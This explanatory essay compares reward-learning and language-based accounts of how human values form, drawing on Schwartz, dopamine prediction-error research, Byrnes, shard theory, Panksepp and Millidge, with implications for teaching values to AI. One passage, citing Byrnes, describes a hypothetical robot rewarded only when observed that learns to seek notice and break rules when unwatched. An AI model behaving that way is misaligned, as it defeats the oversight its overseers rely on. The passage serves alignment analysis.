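# Do human values come from reward and action, or from language? The neuroscience, and what it means for teaching values to AI

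## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Human values are the things people treat as important across many situations, such as honesty, loyalty, fairness or success. Psychologists have long measured them with surveys. More recently, neuroscientists have looked for them in the brain systems that learn from reward. Reward here means any signal, pleasant or not, that makes the behaviour or thought before it more likely to recur. Researchers disagree about how the two bodies of work fit together. Some think a value grows out of reward learning and shows in what a person does, while others think it is mainly a concept that people pick up through language and culture. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because developers can train a system on what people write, on what people do, or on both.

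Suppose a woman says that she values honesty, usually tells the truth, and feels bad when she lies. It seems more workable to treat her value as a disposition behind all three facts than to equate it with any one of them. This disposition, a motivational value, is a lasting tendency to favour honest outcomes and honest ways of acting over others, across many situations. What she says, does and feels is fallible evidence for it, since she might say the same thing to please an interviewer, she may tell the truth only when she expects someone to catch her out, and her bad feeling could be fear of exposure. A value concept is an understanding of what a value is, which a person can have without being motivated by it. A con artist, for example, has to understand honesty very well in order to imitate it.

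### Cause, brain state and evidence

People arguing about the origin of values tend to confuse what produces a value, what a value is in the brain, and what shows that someone has it. The answers can differ even for one value in one person. Suppose that when the woman was six, her parents explained to her why lies hurt people. In that case, words helped produce the value. Thirty years later, the disposition may depend on circuits that select actions without using words. A researcher who meets her may still learn of it only through a verbal report, which is what people say they value in a survey, an interview or an explanation of their choices. So an experiment showing that instruction changes what people choose is evidence about what produces values, but it doesn't establish what they are in the brain. Psychologists' use of questionnaires is also no evidence that values consist of sentences.

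People mean at least three things by the claim that values are "only linguistic". One is that values depend on words, so that nobody could value honesty without the capacity for language. If that were right, a stroke that destroys language should damage a person's values, and infants and animals should have none.

A weaker claim is that values are abstract concepts that a culture passes on. People usually learn such concepts through speech and writing, but someone who already has one might keep it after losing speech. If a patient who could no longer produce a sentence still returned a stranger's wallet, that would count against the claim about words but not the claim about culture.

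Personal values "reflect what people think and state about themselves", according to *Personal values in human life* (Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues, 2017). The paper rejects the most sceptical reading of this, that a value is nothing more than what people say, because self-reported values predict many preferences and overt behaviours. How well they predict conduct is a disputed empirical question.

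### Values in the plural, and the value of an option

Steinert (2023) notes in *Psychology and Value* that most psychologists now distinguish "value" in the singular from "values" in the plural. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, draw a similar line between what they call economic value and core values. Economic value, or decision value, is how much an option is worth to the chooser at the moment of choice. Researchers often estimate it as one number, because a person choosing between chocolate and a salad must weigh taste against health on a common scale. They usually infer this number from the choice, so if the person takes the salad, they conclude that it had the higher value.

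Core values are the kind that motivate a person over the long term. For the woman selling her old car, keeping quiet about the gearbox may have the higher decision value that afternoon, but honesty can still be one of her core values. If she kept quiet every time, we would start to doubt that honesty was one of them. Brosch and Sander suggest that core values partly determine how much worth a person gives to each option in a concrete choice. This is a hypothesis about mechanism, and it could be false even if both kinds of value are real.

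Moral values, such as fairness, are the motivational values that concern how one ought to behave or treat others. A taste for novelty can be as lasting and guide as many choices without being a moral value.

### Schwartz's theory and its surveys

The best-known account of values in the plural comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), he describes values as beliefs closely linked to feeling. They refer to desirable goals and, unlike norms and attitudes, hold across situations. People use them as standards for judging actions and events, and rank them by importance. The trade-off among all the values involved guides an action. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and security but work against stimulation.

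Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups.

| Value | Goal | Some survey items |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | authority, wealth |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | ambitious, capable |
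| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | creativity, freedom |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | social justice, equality |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one meets often | honest, loyal, helpful |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | devout, humble |
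| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | politeness, obedient |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | social order, family security |

The ten values form a circle in which neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, a person pursuing her own success (achievement) will often have less time for friends who need help (benevolence). Two broad oppositions summarise the circle, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and concern for others. Schwartz reports this basic structure in samples from 67 nations, although individuals differ a good deal in which values they put first.

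Schwartz's theory can support both sides of the dispute over origins. He derives values from needs, some of which are plainly biological. But to pursue their goals together, people represent these needs "cognitively (linguistically)" as values they can talk about. Schwartz (2022) adds that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware of them when an action would set one cherished value against another. The theory therefore gives language a role in forming and sharing values without implying that people consult a verbal statement of their values each time they act.

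Schwartz measures values with two questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 or 57 items, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. In the more concrete Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Its developers simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

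The raw ratings need a correction because some people rate nearly everything as important. One method subtracts each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. Someone who rates benevolence 5.5 and averages 5 over all items scores +0.5, while someone who rates it 4 and averages 3 scores +1. The second person gives benevolence a higher priority despite rating it lower.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested them with 57 portraits on 6,059 people in ten countries. In reviewing the older data, they noted that the honesty item in the Value Survey clustered with helpfulness and forgiveness, as a form of caring for people one is close to. The four benevolence portraits in the older questionnaire covered helping, responding to needs, forgiving and loyalty, so the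 woman in the example would have found none about honesty towards friends, let alone towards a stranger buying her car. A benevolence score is therefore a rather imprecise measure of any one moral value.

Schwartz raises the worry that respondents claim values they don't act on, and responds that reported values are linked to behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation. Comparisons between countries are less reliable. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, earlier studies of the 21-item version could distinguish only seven values, and even for those, a difference between two countries' averages might not be meaningful.

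### "Value" as a prediction of reward

In the study of learning, the same word has a much narrower sense. Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, set out the standard rule in two steps:

error = reward + discount × next expected value − current expected value

new value = old value + learning rate × error

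The reward prediction error is the gap between what the learner received and what it expected. The discount is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate is a fraction that sets how far one error shifts the learner's estimate.

Suppose an animal hears a tone with an expected value of 0.4. A reward of 1 arrives, and no further reward follows. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46. If the next tone brings no reward, the error is −0.46 and the value falls to 0.414.

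The middle term of the first equation lets learning spread backwards in time. Suppose the tone has a value of 0.46, the discount is 0.9, and a light with a value of 0 comes on before the tone. When the tone starts, no reward has come yet, but the error is already 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.414, so the light gains some value. After many repetitions, the error moves from the reward to the earliest reliable sign of it. Many neurons that release the chemical dopamine behave much like this error signal, which is why the formula matters so much to neuroscience.

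In this formula, "value" means the discounted sum of present and predicted rewards, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. Such a prediction of reward is not yet a moral value. If a manager rewards candour, telling the truth will come to have a high value for an employee, and that value will fall under a manager who punishes it. Someone who holds honesty as a moral value may tell the truth even when she expects to lose by it. To explain her conduct with the formula, we would have to identify the reward, perhaps approval or relief from guilt, and find evidence for it other than the conduct itself.

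Even when the formula fits behaviour well, people may be learning in some other way. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants who learned by trial and error which response was correct. A model combining short-term memory with a tendency to repeat earlier responses, right or wrong, explained their choices better than models that included the standard rule.

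The formula as it stands describes model-free learning. The learner stores a value for each situation or action, built up from past rewards, and needs no picture of how the world works. In model-based learning, the learner uses such a picture to work out what each action would lead to. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of meeting a stranger whom a mutual acquaintance calls trustworthy. A model-based learner can act on the remark at once. A model-free learner's stored values would change only with experience, or perhaps with vividly imagined experience.

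Researchers commonly link model-based learning with goal-directed action, which stops when the person no longer wants the outcome. They link model-free learning with habit, a response to a situation that persists even then. This distinction doesn't match the one between reward and language, because a sentence can quickly change a model-based learner's choice, but the learner still uses reward to calculate that choice.

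### The brain regions, and what a scan can show

Most of the evidence involves only a few brain regions. Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send signals to several areas, including the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Dudhabhate and Costa find the error signal clearest in the pathway to the lower part of the striatum, called the ventral striatum. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC, lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and its activity tracks decision value for goods as different as food, money and reputation. The language network is a set of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond when people understand or produce language.

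A brain scan can show that activity in the vmPFC rises and falls with how much people like what they see, but the scan alone can't show that they need the vmPFC to choose, because the activity might be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere. Studying patients with brain damage, or lesions, can answer that question better. If patients who lose a region reliably lose an ability, and patients with equally large damage elsewhere keep it, then the region, or the nerve fibers running through it, is necessary for the ability. Even then, the lesion doesn't prove that the region stores the value, because the region might only carry information stored elsewhere.

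In animals, researchers can also switch cells on and off. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Dopamine Prediction Error* that before this was possible, the evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal was largely, if not entirely, correlational. In one experiment they describe, rats already knew that one cue predicted food, so they would normally have learned little about a second cue presented with it. When the experimenters activated dopamine neurons as the food arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. This is evidence that the neurons' firing causes learning, which recordings alone could not have provided.

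Inferring a mental state from brain activity can also mislead. Brosch and Sander describe an experiment in which activity in the striatum increased both when people received money and when they chose to donate it. They take this, together with related findings, to suggest that giving is rewarding. It may be, but the inference depends on how often the striatum is active without reward. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve reward and 40% of tasks that do not, and that half of all tasks involve reward. Activity then raises the probability of reward from one half to two thirds, which is some evidence but far from proof.

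The real figures are uncertain, and Liebenow and colleagues cite rodent studies in which some dopamine neurons responded to rewarding outcomes and others to punishing ones. The case for donation would be stronger with independent evidence, such as people going out of their way to give again when nobody was watching.

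## The view that values grow out of reward learning

In its strongest form, this view holds that every human desire comes, directly or indirectly, from an innate reward function, the rule that determines which events produce reward and how much. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, defends this claim in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* for compassion and justice as well as for hunger and pain. He thinks that innate circuits make certain social experiences rewarding, and that people gradually come to want justice by learning from those rewards.

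### A part that learns and a part that steers

In the chapter *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that doesn't. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random, so its outputs are useless to the animal at first and gradually become useful with experience. The other part, which Byrnes calls the steering part, consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, temperature and much social behaviour. Evolution has fixed most of the steering part's rules. One of them makes a mouse run when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its view, because the blob is often a bird of prey.

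The steering part also sends reward signals to the learning part. According to Byrnes, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status because their innate rewards differ, although the cortex learns in roughly the same way in both. A goal such as getting out of debt can't be innate, because the steering part has no representation of debt. It has to form in the learning part, under the influence of innate drives.

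Some evidence for the division comes from counting cell types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review recent atlases of the whole mouse brain. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many more distinct types of neuron than the cortex and cerebellum, despite having far fewer neurons. The cortex mostly repeats the same few types. We would expect this if the cortex runs a general method of learning while the deeper regions hold hundreds of separate innate rules.

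Chen and Macosko also list compassion and curiosity among the innate drives. The cell counts can't establish that, because circuits for swallowing and body temperature would also need specialised cells. Experiments on single circuits provide better evidence. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic assessment of Byrnes's work, cites a study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. But a mouse's need for company is very different from a person's loyalty to a friend.

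### From another person's approval to pride

An innate circuit that rewards honesty has to respond to something like a friend's admiration, but a newborn has no concept of admiration. To solve this, Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Suppose a child sees a spider, and an innate detector in her brainstem sets off alarm. A predictor in the learning part of her brain learns which thoughts tend to come just before the alarm. Later, when someone tells her there is a spider behind her, the thought activates the predictor, and its output sets off the alarm even though she hasn't seen the spider.

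*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) extends this to other people's feelings. Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" whose output depends on how another person seems to feel, on whether one sees that person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake in the encounter. His description amounts roughly to a product:

reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

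Suppose, with invented figures, that a friend (1) looks hurt (−0.5) in an encounter of importance 0.8. The observer's reward is 1 × 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4, so the friend's pain is unpleasant to see. If the person were an enemy (−1), the reward would be +0.4, and the observer would feel spiteful pleasure at the enemy's pain.

In 2025, Byrnes gave the name "Approval Reward" to the part of this output that arises when a friend, or someone we admire, is thinking about us. Suppose the woman from the earlier example, who values honesty, is six and admits to breaking a cup. Her father looks at her and smiles. Since he is looking at her, he is almost certainly thinking about her, and according to Byrnes, eye contact like this activates the circuit especially strongly. After enough such moments, she wants her father to feel good about her and what she does, which is narrower than wanting him to feel good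 in general.

The reward then has to spread to reactions she only imagines. Under the standard learning rule, this shouldn't last. If she owned up to something in private, expected approval and got none, the reward prediction error would be negative, and each good deed that nobody noticed would lower the value of the next. Byrnes answers in *Social drives 1* (2025) that the predictors act upstream of the reward signal. When she imagines her father's approval, the thought itself produces some real reward, so she has no reason to unlearn it. He thinks evolution had good reason to build brains this way, because a person whose fear of a spider stopped when she closed her eyes would be in danger.

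Once imagined approval is rewarding, she can get a little of that reward at any time by picturing how she would look to people she admires. Byrnes thinks that people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that pride in following a norm consists of doing this. When she sells her car thirty years later, she can tell the buyer about the gearbox without thinking of her father, because she feels good imagining herself as an honest seller and bad imagining herself as a cheat.

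Byrnes contrasts this with a robot in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever they noticed the robot following a rule, Byrnes would expect the robot to learn to want to be noticed, and to break the rule when that person was away. In his account, the human reward function differs because it responds to a person's own thoughts as well as to what others detect. He explains long-term plans in the same way. In his view, someone who saves for three months to buy a car is already getting a reward while she seems to be suffering for a later benefit, because she is proud of her self-control and probably tells her friends about it.

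On this account, Approval Reward doesn't always lead people to behave well. Byrnes thinks it may have only a slight effect when a person is sure that nobody will ever find out. It also produces credit-seeking, flattery and blame avoidance.

This view has more difficulty explaining punishment. People often punish those who break a norm, and approval can sustain this once everyone sees punishing as a sign of support for the norm. But approval can't explain how people came to see it that way. Byrnes tentatively suggests that it started with private quarrels. People get angry with anyone who makes their own lives worse, and onlookers learn to infer from someone's anger what that person cares about. After that, a person can show that she cares about honesty by getting angry with liars.

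Nobody has yet found the compassion / spite circuit. Byrnes guesses that the cells that register when someone is thinking about another person are in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. He is less specific about the cells that distinguish friends from enemies, which he says are probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. He is confident about innate detectors and learned predictors but much less confident about the particular social circuits, which he describes as "oversimplified at best". He concedes that two, three or seven circuits could do what he attributes to one. According to Asterisk, testing the details would probably take very large brain-mapping projects.

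The psychological claim is easier to believe than the anatomical one, and could be true without it. But people can approve of almost anything. The mechanism that makes people proud of honesty in one group would make them proud of baggy jeans in another. So even if Byrnes is right about the motive, the people around a child largely determine what the child takes pride in, by their words as well as their example. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks values are mainly learned concepts, has disputed this account with him.

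### Shard theory and the baby's juice

AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. They share Byrnes's assumption that most of the cortex starts out random. They also assume that the brain constantly learns to predict what comes next, and that a fairly crude innate system strengthens whatever thoughts led to reward. With these assumptions, they try to explain human values using much simpler reward circuits than Byrnes proposes.

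Their example is a hungry baby who gets some apple juice into her mouth. An innate circuit detects the sugar and produces reward, which strengthens the processes in her brain that led to the sip. At first, these amount to a reflex to reach for a juice pouch when she sees one. She can't yet look for juice that is out of sight, because she has no model of the room.

She acquires such a model as she gets better at predicting her surroundings. One day the juice is behind her, and she happens to turn round, sees it and drinks. The reward now strengthens the turn as well as the reach. Because her brain was representing the juice as behind her, the turn becomes linked to that representation, and she is more likely to turn the next time she believes juice is there. After many such episodes, and once she can plan, the thought of juice makes her favour plans that end in drinking it.

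Pope and Turner call this collection of influences a juice shard. The baby will have many other shards, such as one that draws her towards friendly adults, and her plans emerge from the competition between them. When Pope and Turner say that shards "bid" for plans, they mean that circuits make some plans more likely than others. They think most shards are no more like agents than a thermostat is.

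A shard is most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Most of the rewards that taught people to care about children, such as a child's smile, came when they were with the child. Pope and Turner similarly explain why volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. The setting resembled earlier ones in which obeying a parent or teacher had brought reward.

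These explanations came after the facts they explain. Pope and Turner say they couldn't have predicted how many of Milgram's volunteers would obey, and they report an experiment on pigeons that seems to contradict their explanation of why people persist with failing projects. The theory does rule out some things that don't happen, such as tall sunflowers making people timid. But we rarely have a record of the rewards in a person's life, so it is easy to imagine a history that would fit whatever the person does.

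Shards also differ from motivational values. Pope and Turner count any context-dependent influence on decisions as a value, even a liking for doughnuts, but the kind of honesty that matters here has to hold across many situations. If a girl's parents reward her for owning up, the theory readily explains why she is honest with them, but explains less well why she is honest with a stranger about a gearbox. Moral reflection, imitation and absorbing a culture are obvious ways her honesty could extend to strangers, and Pope and Turner acknowledge that their account leaves these out.

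Critics who know the neuroscience of learning make a related objection, that shard theory neglects top-down influences, meaning the effects of a person's goals and beliefs on what she notices, learns and does. Reward does affect attention, and people keep noticing coloured circles that once earned them money. But people also direct their attention according to a goal, as when a student makes herself listen to a dull lecture, and this appears to rely on a partly different brain network. Someone who loves juice may leave a colleague's bottle in the fridge because he realises the colleague would be upset, even if nobody has ever punished him for taking juice. People also learn many of the concepts behind long-term plans by listening to and watching others.

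Pope and Turner have a partial answer. Their theory includes shards that plan, and they give the example of a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle because she knows that seeing sweets will tempt her. They could add that the thought of an upset colleague activates a different shard, which earlier quarrels had strengthened. This may be right, but it would mean that beliefs determine which of a person's values come into play, and people acquire many of their beliefs through language. Byrnes also thinks shard theory doesn't adequately explain why people are not ruthless. He attributes this mostly to a specific innate social reward.

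### The emotions that mammals share

If innate rewards shape values, it matters what those rewards are. In one of the best-known answers, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that all mammals share a small number of emotional systems, mostly in regions below the cortex. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) summarises the seven-system version he set out with Lucy Biven. In the table, the ventral tegmental area is a source of dopamine in the midbrain, the nucleus accumbens is part of the ventral striatum, and the periaqueductal grey is another midbrain region.

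| System | What it drives | Main regions |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploration, and the pursuit of food, safety and company | Dopamine pathways around the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
| Rage | Attack on a specific threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| Fear | Freezing, then flight | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
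| Lust | Courtship and reproduction | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| Care | Tenderness towards offspring and loved ones | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| Panic/grief | Distress at separation, which drives animals back to one another | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| Play | Friendly contests that build bonds and skills | Midline thalamus, though the location is less certain |

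Sarma and Hay propose, informally, that human values combine these mammalian values with human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They wanted a starting point for AI systems that would infer human values by watching people. A system with a better first guess should need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns.

They also suggest that conflicts between cultures may be shallower than they look. Suppose one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will please both. Cultures might likewise hold incompatible positions that rest on compatible needs. But they offer no evidence that real moral disputes are like this. Two people who both feel tenderness towards their children can still disagree about whether to put their own children before strangers'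 children.

Care and grief are plausible roots of loyalty, but nothing on the list looks much like fairness or honesty. Cognition and culture would have to produce these from the seven systems, and the decomposition doesn't specify how, or how much each component contributes. Sarma and Hay themselves insist that mammalian values are not the same as human values.

Researchers also dispute the systems themselves. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) note sharp disagreement over how much of emotion is innate. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct emotions through social inference, and that much of the animal research rests on questionable interpretations. Sarma and colleagues respond by calling for a programme to replicate the key findings before anyone builds AI on them. Even researchers who believe in innate drives disagree with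 each other. The table places rage and fear partly in the amygdala, while Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the part of the brain that learns from scratch. The reward view depends on there being some innate social rewards, even if Panksepp's list isn't exactly right, and Barrett's criticism makes it harder to assume that any particular list is correct.

### Desire as a kind of reward

Byrnes, Pope and Turner mainly explain what produces a desire, while the philosopher Timothy Schroeder makes a claim about what a desire is. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he observes that wanting something usually goes with a tendency to pursue it, pleasure at getting it, and reward in the sense of learning theory. He identifies desire with reward, whereas philosophers have mostly identified it with the tendency to act or with the pleasure.

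According to Schroeder, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward. He means that when the brain represents the thing as happening, the representation tends to help produce the reward signal that drives learning. The person doesn't have to think "that would be a reward", which would require a theory of learning. If a father wants his daughter to be safe, the news that she has arrived will tend to raise the signal, and the news of an accident will tend to lower it. The signal ordinarily also affects what he does and how he feels, but Schroeder denies that either action or pleasure is essential to desire. People can want things they can't affect, as when a man wants his late mother not to have suffered. And a person with severe depression may feel almost no pleasure and still want her children to do well.

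With Nomy Arpaly, Schroeder later applied the theory to morality in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They argue that a person of good will is someone who desires what is right or good for its own sake. On this account, the honest seller wants to treat the buyer honestly, so she doesn't have to consult a rule or overcome her desires with reason. The value she places on honesty would then be, at least partly, a lasting connection between her representation of honest dealing and her brain's reward signal. That connection is not verbal, though words might have helped to create it.

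The usual counterexample to Schroeder's theory is an imaginary creature whose reward signal alters some stored connections but never affects how the creature acts or feels. The theory implies that this creature has desires, which many people find hard to accept. One could reply that the theory describes what desire turns out to be in creatures like us, as chemistry describes what water turns out to be, and that we should judge odd cases by the science. In that case, the theory is only as strong as the evidence that dopamine carries a reward signal of this kind.

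### Why people refuse pleasure

The most familiar objection to all of these theories is that people are not hedonists. An employee reports a fraud and loses a job she enjoyed. Many people say they would refuse a lifetime of pleasure from an electrode in the brain, even if it were safe. If reward learning produced their values, it seems they should accept the electrode.

The objection partly depends on equating reward with pleasure, and a reward need not feel good. But a different version of the objection remains, since one can ask why people don't simply try to maximise the reward signal.

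Pope and Turner answer that reward shapes values without being what those values aim at. The thoughts that led the baby to sip were about juice, not about her sugar circuit, so the reward strengthened her concern with juice. When someone offers her the electrode years later, she foresees that she would lie in bed and stop drinking juice, seeing friends and doing her work, so everything she has learned to care about gives her a reason to refuse. Pope and Turner accept that some people also come to value pleasure for its own sake, but as one value among others.

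This explains why people would refuse the electrode better than what would happen if they tried it. Rats with electrodes in their reward pathways have pressed a lever until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water. Once a person had tried the electrode, reward would strengthen the thoughts that led to using it, as happens with addictive drugs. So the theory implies that people's values can keep them from trying the electrode but may change once they have.

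Byrnes also separates a desire from the reward behind it. In *Social drives 1*, he defines a desire as a learned concept, such as world peace or a nap, that was active just before a reward and has come to seem good in itself. His version is stricter because a desire persists only while it continues to predict reward, and otherwise the person unlearns it. The employee who reports the fraud therefore needs some reward to keep her honest through months of unemployment. Byrnes would expect that reward to come mainly from pride, or from sympathy for the people the fraud harmed.

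Finding admiration rewarding doesn't mean she cares only about admiration, because the source of a reward can differ from the object of a desire. A hungry man, for example, wants soup, not a change in his hypothalamus. A better test of what she cares about is whether she would be content to fool everyone into admiring her for an honesty she lacked. Some people would be and others wouldn't, and Byrnes's account allows for both.

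Pride could explain almost any conduct, so here too the reward needs evidence other than the conduct it is meant to explain. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who in his experience understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. They would have the concept of honesty without the motive to be honest. This fits the view, but Byrnes is relying on his acquaintance with a few people and has no measurements of their reward signals. A proper test would weaken the reward signal in someone who already held a principle. If the view is right, that person should gradually stop acting on the principle but still be able to explain why it matters.

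## The view that values are mainly concepts learned through language

Beren Millidge agrees with Byrnes about much of how the brain learns, but disagrees about where human values come from. In a 2023 essay, he argued that values such as fairness are mainly concepts that people absorb from language and culture. He thinks these concepts are only loosely connected to innate drives and can guide behavior independently of them. He called the proposal speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details, though he believed the main idea.

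### What food and shelter leave undecided

The argument starts with the limits of basic rewards. Hunger, thirst and cold produce strong rewards and punishments, and people learn quickly what to do about them. But most people in rich countries can meet these needs fairly easily. After that, according to Millidge, basic rewards become rare and give people little guidance on choices they still have to make, such as whether to become a nurse or an accountant, or how to divide an inheritance.

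Millidge thinks people with no pressing needs rely on what they have learned to expect. Most of the cortex learns by predicting what the person will see and hear next, which doesn't require reward. Much of what people hear is other people talking about how to behave, so the cortex builds a detailed model of what one should do in that culture. A person can then ask herself what she should do and act on the answer. Millidge uses this to explain why social roles influence comfortable people so strongly, and why people start to abandon those roles when they endanger basic necessities.

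An abstract concept could affect action in two ways. First, the prefrontal cortex can produce a plan that fits a description such as "what a fair person would do", without needing a reward at the time. Second, the cortex sends signals to the regions that release dopamine, so a thought can change the reward itself. Millidge's example is that people fear a real snake but not a photograph of one, because the cortex overrides the fear response. If the cortex can do that, he reasons, it can also generate reward for an abstract idea, and the brain will then learn from that reward.

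### How a child might come to value fairness

Millidge divides a value into a concept, a learned evaluation of the concept, and a set of mental habits. For example, a boy might hear "that's not fair" when his sister takes the larger slice of cake, when a referee ignores a foul, and when a teacher punishes the whole class for what one pupil did. These scenes look different, but one concept helps him predict what people will say about all of them. Millidge expects children to form such concepts readily, because people constantly judge one another by them and most parents teach them on purpose. So far the boy has only a value concept, which lets him predict that his parents will call a division unfair even if he doesn't mind it himself.

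The evaluation forms as his brain learns to predict reward from the concept. People use "fair" together with "good" and "right", words he already likes to hear, and they praise him for sharing and scold him for grabbing. Millidge thinks ordinary model-free learning is enough for this, provided it works on the cortex's concepts instead of raw sights and sounds. If the cortex has already classified an act as unfair, the striatum only has to learn what reward to expect. This would explain how people can want something as abstract as justice. It also makes reward more important to the account than the emphasis on language suggests.

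Reward then strengthens habits of thought as well as habits of action. Whenever the boy has something to divide, he first asks what each person has already had, and thirty years later he still does this when planning his staff's holidays. These habits resemble Pope and Turner's shards, though Millidge thinks the ones that matter for values mostly govern thought rather than behaviour.

A mental habit can outlast the beliefs behind it. The manager may become convinced that parents of young children should choose their weeks first, and still find himself counting everyone's days. Because the concept, the evaluation and the habit can stop matching in this way, Millidge can explain why people act against values they sincerely profess. People may also give in to temptation, as when the manager keeps the best week of August for himself.

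### Conversations and political opinions

The account explains well how people's values change through conversation. Suppose a colleague tells the manager what the school holidays are like for a single parent. Nobody rewards the manager for listening, but afterwards he associates fairness more with need and less with equal numbers of days, and he thinks worse of his own rota. Millidge doesn't find this surprising, because he thinks the brain has no store of values that new information can't change.

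He offers a similar explanation for why political opinions cluster, even when they have no logical connection. He thinks the cortex represents concepts roughly as points in a space, with related concepts close together, and that the learned evaluation varies smoothly across it. To put made-up numbers on this, let each concept have two coordinates and let

evaluation = 0.8 × first coordinate + 0.1 × second coordinate

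Fairness, at (1, 0), gets an evaluation of 0.8. An unfamiliar tax, at (0.1, 0.9), gets 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. If a woman's political allies spend months calling the tax fair, her representation of it might move to (0.6, 0.5), which would raise its evaluation to 0.48 + 0.05 = 0.53. She would come to favour the tax without experiencing its effects, and perhaps without hearing an argument for it. Millidge thinks that most propaganda works like this and that repetition alone is often enough.

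The reward view can also explain these clusters. The woman may have adopted the tax because her friends approve of people who support it. One way to test this is to see whether she still moves somewhat toward the tax when she hears the repetition from people whose opinion of her doesn't matter to her, as she should if association is responsible rather than approval. Conversation also often fails to change anyone's values, which Millidge explains by saying that people discount or avoid sources they distrust. They do, but unless we can say in advance which sources a person will discount, his account fits both the conversations that change people and the ones that don't.

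### Byrnes's reply, and what is left of the dispute

Byrnes welcomed the essay but saw no reason to give words priority over wordless concepts. Some words have several meanings, and people can easily value one but not another. For example, the manager cares about fair treatment but not about fair hair. People also sometimes struggle to articulate their values, and inner speech seems to matter much more in some people's mental lives than in others'.

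Millidge agreed about literal words. He explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract, high-level representations in the cortex. He thinks that language shapes these representations and that they mostly correspond to it. This is a much weaker claim than that values depend on words, and patients who keep their values after losing speech would no longer be evidence against his view. But he can no longer count every abstract value as evidence that language is important, since a child might form some of the same representations by watching people share.

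Byrnes and Millidge also disagreed about what counts as a basic reward. Byrnes pointed out that someone who is neither hungry nor cold still wants status, and he put impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. If he is right, culture has less room to determine what comfortable people want. Millidge accepted that status is directly rewarding, but replied that people gain it by living up to whatever those around them value, so the same drive can produce very different behavior in different places.

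By this point the two positions are close. Byrnes said that his social drives and circumstances had led him to think acting with integrity is good, and that he now has some motivation to do it even when he is certain he wouldn't be caught doing otherwise. Millidge could describe fairness in almost the same terms. In a reply to another reader, Millidge said that innate rewards shape adult values significantly and that the question is one of degree. He had stressed language and culture because he thought people underrated them.

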